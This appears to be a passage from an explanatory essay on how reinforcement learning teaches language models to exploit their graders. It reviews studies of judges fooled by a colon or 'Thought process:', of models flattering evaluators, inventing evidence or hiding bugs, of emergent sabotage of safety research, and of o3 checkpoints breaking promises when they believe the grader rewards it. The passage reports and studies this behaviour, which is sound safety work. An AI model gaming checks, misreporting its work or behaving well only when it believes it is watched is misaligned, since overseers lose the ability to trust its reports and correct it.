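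The same thing happens with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. Throughout training, both the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger model graded the answers to unfamiliar questions. The gap between their scores showed that the models were learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

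Their remedy was to leave out a random part of the rubric at every training step. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best, and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3 percent on a difficult part of HealthBench and up to 7 percent on a benchmark of research questions. Dropping criteria probably helps because the model can't tune its answers to one fixed list. It does not remove the incentive to exploit the judge, because if the criteria have equal weights, the average reward is the same as with the full rubric, and a trick that works on every criterion would still raise it.

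### Tricks that work on judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that LLM judges often accepted an "answer" that consisted only of a colon or the words "Thought process:", even when they had the correct answer to compare it with. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the model began to produce little besides such answers.

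In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that their model opened with compliments to the user and praised its own answers, so they added criteria that penalised both habits. Models also write longer answers than necessary, agree with whatever the user believes, and vouch for their own work. A report might end with "I have checked every figure against its source" although the agent checked none of them. To detect this, a judge needs to see the agent's tool calls as well as the report.

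Such tricks can exploit the judge or the rubric. If a rubric rewards a financial report for discussing risks, an agent may add standard warnings that apply to any company. The judge correctly marks the report as discussing risks, so the criterion is at fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing such defects before training, because most other methods only limit the damage during training.

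Brown says that LLM judges are often good at recognising a trick after the model has used it, if a person could recognise it too, and suggests keeping a collection of known examples. Telling the model in advance not to cheat is less reliable. Checking afterwards will miss tricks that look like good work to both judges and people.

Having the judge reason in writing before it gives a score seems at first sight to help. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), with a setup like Gao's. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges on its preferences. Models trained with judges that didn't reason soon learned to exploit them, while models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the large model.

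But they achieved this partly by learning to write deceptive answers that also fooled the large model. The same answers scored well on Arena-Hard, which uses other LLM judges. A second judge can expose a trick that works only on the first, as in the dropout experiment, but it can also share the first judge's weakness. In the Berkeley experiment with simulated users, one assistant's score from its judges rose by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained version.

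### How often experts agree

LLM judges are usually tested against people, who often disagree with one another. In GDPval, professionals compared pieces of work from their own field without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. In HealthBench's tests, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on individual criteria about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

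If each expert independently picks the better of two pieces of work with probability *q*, two experts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. In the earlier formula for faulty graders, *a* and *b* would then both be about 0.18 and the slope would be 0.65, so training on one expert's verdicts would still favor better work on average. The majority verdict of three such experts would be right about 92 percent of the time.

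This treats every disagreement as a mistake, which is too harsh. An expert who gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 will prefer draft A in the example above, and one who gives it 0.4 will prefer draft B. Adding more experts would not settle the disagreement, because they differ about what the report is for. Averaging their verdicts would train the agent on a compromise that may suit neither kind of reader. It would be better to ask the client what matters and put the answer in the task.

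Expert judgment is also slow. In GDPval, experts took more than an hour on average to compare two pieces of work. At one hour per rollout and $100 an hour, grading the rollouts for a single update on Xiaomi's scale would cost about $2.5 million. A reward model trained on a sample of expert verdicts is much cheaper, but it brings back the problem that Gao and colleagues measured.

Human graders may copy a chatbot's verdicts, in which case the developer pays human rates for an LLM judge without knowing which LLM it is. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work.

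### Training on approval

An agent can also exploit people's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward predicts what people will approve of. The models answered questions about a long passage or wrote programs, and evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

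After training, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 points on the programming task. On the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote programs that were harder to read, with bugs that were harder to find. The reward led to this behavior without any instruction to deceive.

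Measuring the graders' accuracy before training would not have revealed the problem, as with the trick phrase in the earlier example. The evaluators had little time, and a specialist with an afternoon would catch more. But a manager reading an agent's financial model may also have no more than ten minutes.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests and trials with users had gone well. The later experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that replacing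 people with LLM judges doesn't solve the problem, since a model can learn to persuade a judge too.

Critiques written by a model can help human graders. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to point out faults in code. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The critic sometimes reported faults that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. The same approach could work for grading a report if the critic checks the report's claims against the sources and an expert decides whether the omissions matter.

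The table compares the graders. It puts real-world outcomes, such as election results, with fixed checks because a program can score them.

| Grader | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Random error | Exploitable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | Low per rollout, but a good check can be expensive to write | Seconds or minutes for a test, up to years for an outcome | Only goals that a program can recognise | Low for tests, high for outcomes that depend on luck | Gaps in the tests, leaked solutions and errors in the answer key |
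| LLM judge | Moderate, rising with the length of the work and the number of criteria | Usually seconds or minutes | Almost any written work, though less reliable where the judge can't check the facts | Moderate, because verdicts vary between runs, but repeating them helps | High, including padding, flattery, self-praise and vague criteria |
| People | High, especially for experts | Minutes to hours per rollout, plus the time to find graders | Widest, including qualities that nobody thought to list | High, since even experts often disagree | Persuasive mistakes, especially when graders are short of time |

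## How training environments teach agents to aim at the grader

Federico Cassano of Cursor told Sequoia Capital that when a model recognises an artificial environment, it sometimes tries tricks it has learned for getting a better reward there. He gave this as one reason for copying users' computers as closely as possible. A model that tries these tricks has learned to recognise environments where a grader scores its work, as well as how to write code. Cassano gave no figures to show how common the behaviour is or whether a closer copy makes it rarer.

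### Signs that models recognise training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, brings together several measurements of how much models notice about their graders. Two come from Anthropic, which examined its models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. With Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

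Claude Fable 5's activations differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is the strongest of these results because it shows that the representation affects the model's behaviour. We would expect the reward to fall if the model had been using its knowledge of the grader to score well, but suppressing part of a network's activity can also do unrelated damage.

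Højmark and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. In tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, two checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of rollouts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. Because the actions were more frequent than the written mentions, a developer who only reads the model's reasoning will miss some of the behaviour.

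None of these results compares real data with synthetic data. Even an environment built from a real bug report can look like an exercise, with a short written task, a frozen copy of the code and nobody to ask. Records of real use might contain fewer of these cues, but that is still an assumption.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic has also studied what a model learns when its environments reward cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described them or by describing them in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model in coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating, taken from Anthropic's production training.

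The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals, and tried to sabotage safety research. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Three changes worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Højmark and colleagues describe it as only a partial remedy, since later work found that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

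The inoculation result suggests that what a model learns from an environment depends on the instructions as well as the reward. If the grader rewards a trick that the instructions forbid, the model learns to act against its instructions, but if the instructions allow the trick, the model can earn the same reward without disobeying them. The researchers had taught the model how to cheat beforehand, so the study is better evidence of the effects of cheating than of how often a model would discover it unaided.

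### How training spreads habits it doesn't reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology to explain how training can spread a habit that the reward ignores. Let *s* be 1 if a rollout shows some trait, such as self-praise, and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of *s* is the trait's frequency. Let ω be the probability of a rollout after an update divided by its probability before. Then

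change in the trait's frequency = E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] = Cov(ω, *s*)

where E is an average over rollouts from before the update. The second step works because ω averages 1. Cov, the covariance, is positive if rollouts with the trait gain probability on average.

Suppose half of an agent's rollouts are correct, and the agent praises its own work in 60 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Self-praise then appears in 40 percent of all rollouts. If an update makes every correct rollout 10 percent more probable and every wrong one 10 percent less probable, self-praise rises to 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 42 percent, even though the grader didn't check for it.

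The equation is exact for any trait visible in the output. However, it requires the probabilities from after the update, so developers can't use it alone to predict which habits will spread next.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice sums, each with a hint from the user. The hint was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

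A random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so a model that can't do the sum doubles its accuracy by copying a hint that is right half the time. The grader made no mistakes here, so even a perfect grader doesn't prevent this kind of learning. Real data might not prevent it either, because real users' suggestions are often right. An agent would need practice with plausible but wrong suggestions, which are probably easier to generate than to find.

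The researchers also ran a simulation with a fixed list of possible actions, and a trait could not spread if none of the actions showed it. Training can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries, so there is a practical reason to teach a model about cheating before studying the effects of cheating, as Anthropic did.

### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

A habit such as following hints needs no idea of a grader. Højmark and colleagues study a more general tendency, which they call reward-seeking. It is the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates this from reward hacking, which is about the action and not the reason for it:

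| | Acts as the designers intended | Exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the reward | Decides not to hard-code the answers to a test, because the grader would probably catch it | Hard-codes the answers, because this would score higher |
| Doesn't reason about the reward | Solves the task | A game-playing agent steers a boat in circles because this earns points |

The first case is the hardest to deal with because the model does the right thing and deserves its reward, so training has nothing to correct. But the good behaviour depends on the model's belief that a grader would catch bad behaviour. If the model later concludes that nobody is checking, or that the check is weak, it may act differently. The same belief may also lead it to do well in safety evaluations.

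A model can aim for a high score without having a single, stable goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hard-coding test cases or playing down problems, though the pattern is still somewhat incoherent. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of similar motives plausible. A test for one of these motives could therefore miss the others.

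### Opposite beliefs about the same grader

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a model that tries to help its users and one that tries to score well with its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Putting a conflict between user and grader in the prompt doesn't work well, since capable models may recognise it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

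Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, describing a fictional world, and fine-tuned the model on them. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate an example.

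The two parties must disagree. In early experiments, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about one party at a time, and the models inferred that the others agreed with it. A model that adopts the grader's style because it believes its users agree with the grader may only be trying to please those users.

The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used a given style, such as double quotation marks. If the rate is *r*₁ when the grader is said to reward the style and *r*₂ when the other party is said to prefer it, the measure is

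gap = ln(*r*₁ ÷ (1 − *r*₁)) − ln(*r*₂ ÷ (1 − *r*₂))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a style is already very common or very rare. For example, a rate of 95 percent can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues think the training was at fault rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. The method did detect a shift from there towards users.

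### Later versions of o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, both directions of preference and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

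On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The researchers checked several other explanations but found none that adequately accounted for the trend.

The growth was clear in short Python problems, but results were mixed in a set of agentic programming exercises, which are closer to ordinary coding work. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the two differ. The models may seek reward less in the agentic tasks, or they may recall the documents less often.

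Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

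Measured with the formula, the gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty accounted for most of the difference. The improvement in behaviour is large but fragile, because the opposite belief removes it. In a second test, which involved falsifying reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

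These results describe unfinished models with false beliefs that the researchers had given them, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. They also can't show which environments in the run caused the change. Flawed graders are one possible cause. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was much more sensitive to the grader than the original. For one coding style, beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

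In a small replication done as a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards. Reward-seeking therefore doesn't seem to follow automatically from using verifiable rewards. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have been too limited or too different from o3's to have this effect, but two models are not enough to tell.

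### Why variety can favour aiming at the grader

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, hypothesizes that more diverse training environments make reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

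A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen when the amount of training is fixed. Suppose an agent has 1,000 practice rollouts, split evenly among its environments. A skill that works in only one environment reaches a success rate of *n* ÷ (*n* + 100) after *n* rollouts there. Working out what the grader checks is slower to learn, with a success rate of *n* ÷ (*n* + 400), but it carries over completely, so all 1,000 rollouts count towards it and it reaches 71 percent however many environments there are. The local skill reaches 91 percent with one environment, the same 71 percent with four, and 9 percent with 100, where each environment gets only 10 rollouts.

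*Physics of RL* itself uses a different model. If a model reasons about the reward in a fraction *p* of its rollouts, then

average reward = *p* × (average reward when it does) + (1 − *p*) × (average reward when it doesn't)

Training therefore raises *p* in an environment if reasoning about the reward leads to higher reward there. The post assumes that this reasoning is rare at first, gives an early advantage and transfers well between environments, while skills specific to one environment hardly transfer. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking takes over once the number of environments passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when the reasoning is rarer at the start.

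Its author calls some of the assumptions strong and unrealistic, and warns against taking the details too seriously. In the model, training continues until nothing changes any more, and each added environment increases the total amount of training. The calculation above instead divides a fixed number of rollouts among the environments, as a developer with a fixed budget would have to.

Training in varied environments also favours honest skills that transfer between them. In the discussion of the post, a reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of careful reading and debugging. Whether agents learn to aim at the grader depends on whether this earns more reward than doing the task well, and in many environments it does. For example, many of the coding tasks that OpenAI audited had tests that required details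 missing from the instructions. In such tasks, an agent that guesses what the tests check has an advantage even if it never cheats.

Following the advice to keep adding synthetic environments often adds less variety than expected, because the generated environments share a grader. Agent World Model, for example, uses the same kind of language-model judge for its shops, calendars and music services. Whatever an agent learns about getting high scores from that judge in one application is useful in all the others. Another thousand applications would make the skills specific to each one a smaller share of what the agent learns, but wouldn't make the judge any less predictable.

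New environments don't remove reward-seeking the way they remove simpler shortcuts. If an agent has learned that the longest answer is usually right, a developer can add tasks where the longest answer is wrong. But every added task comes with a grader, and an agent that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will still score well.

Repairing faulty environments helps, but developers can repair only the faults they notice. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that this process probably leaves the hacks that are harder to catch, and lists as an open question whether models will develop increasingly complex hacks as a result. Using only a small set of environments is also risky, because an agent can learn the peculiarities of each one. Developers would probably do better to vary the graders along with the tasks, and to state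 in the instructions everything that a grader checks.

### Real tasks and live users as possible remedies

Real data could reduce reward-seeking if real tasks contain fewer signs that the model is being tested, or if their variety makes the grader harder to predict. None of these studies tested that. A fair comparison would train copies of one model on real and planted bugs of similar difficulty, with equally reliable tests and the same instructions about what those tests check. It would then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy. If the tests were not equally reliable, a smaller gap after training on real bugs might only mean that their tests had fewer holes.

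The content of the tasks may matter as well. OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improves behaviour well beyond those scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own synthetic data. It worked on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but much less well on other models. They suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. The replication did not compare real scenarios with synthetic ones.

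Live feedback removes some signs of an artificial environment because the users and their work are real, but it also makes the user a grader. Composer's unnecessary questions, for example, protected its reward without getting the user's work done. A model trained this way might optimize less for passing test suites and more for getting people to click "accept".

The existing measure could miss this change. It compares what a grader rewards with what users prefer, and these overlap in live training, so the gap might shrink even if the model were still working for approval. A better comparison would lead one copy of the model to believe that users keep code that looks finished but are better served by code that is easy to check, and lead another copy to believe the reverse. If each copy wrote the kind of code it believed users keep, live training would have replaced the original grader with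 users' approval.
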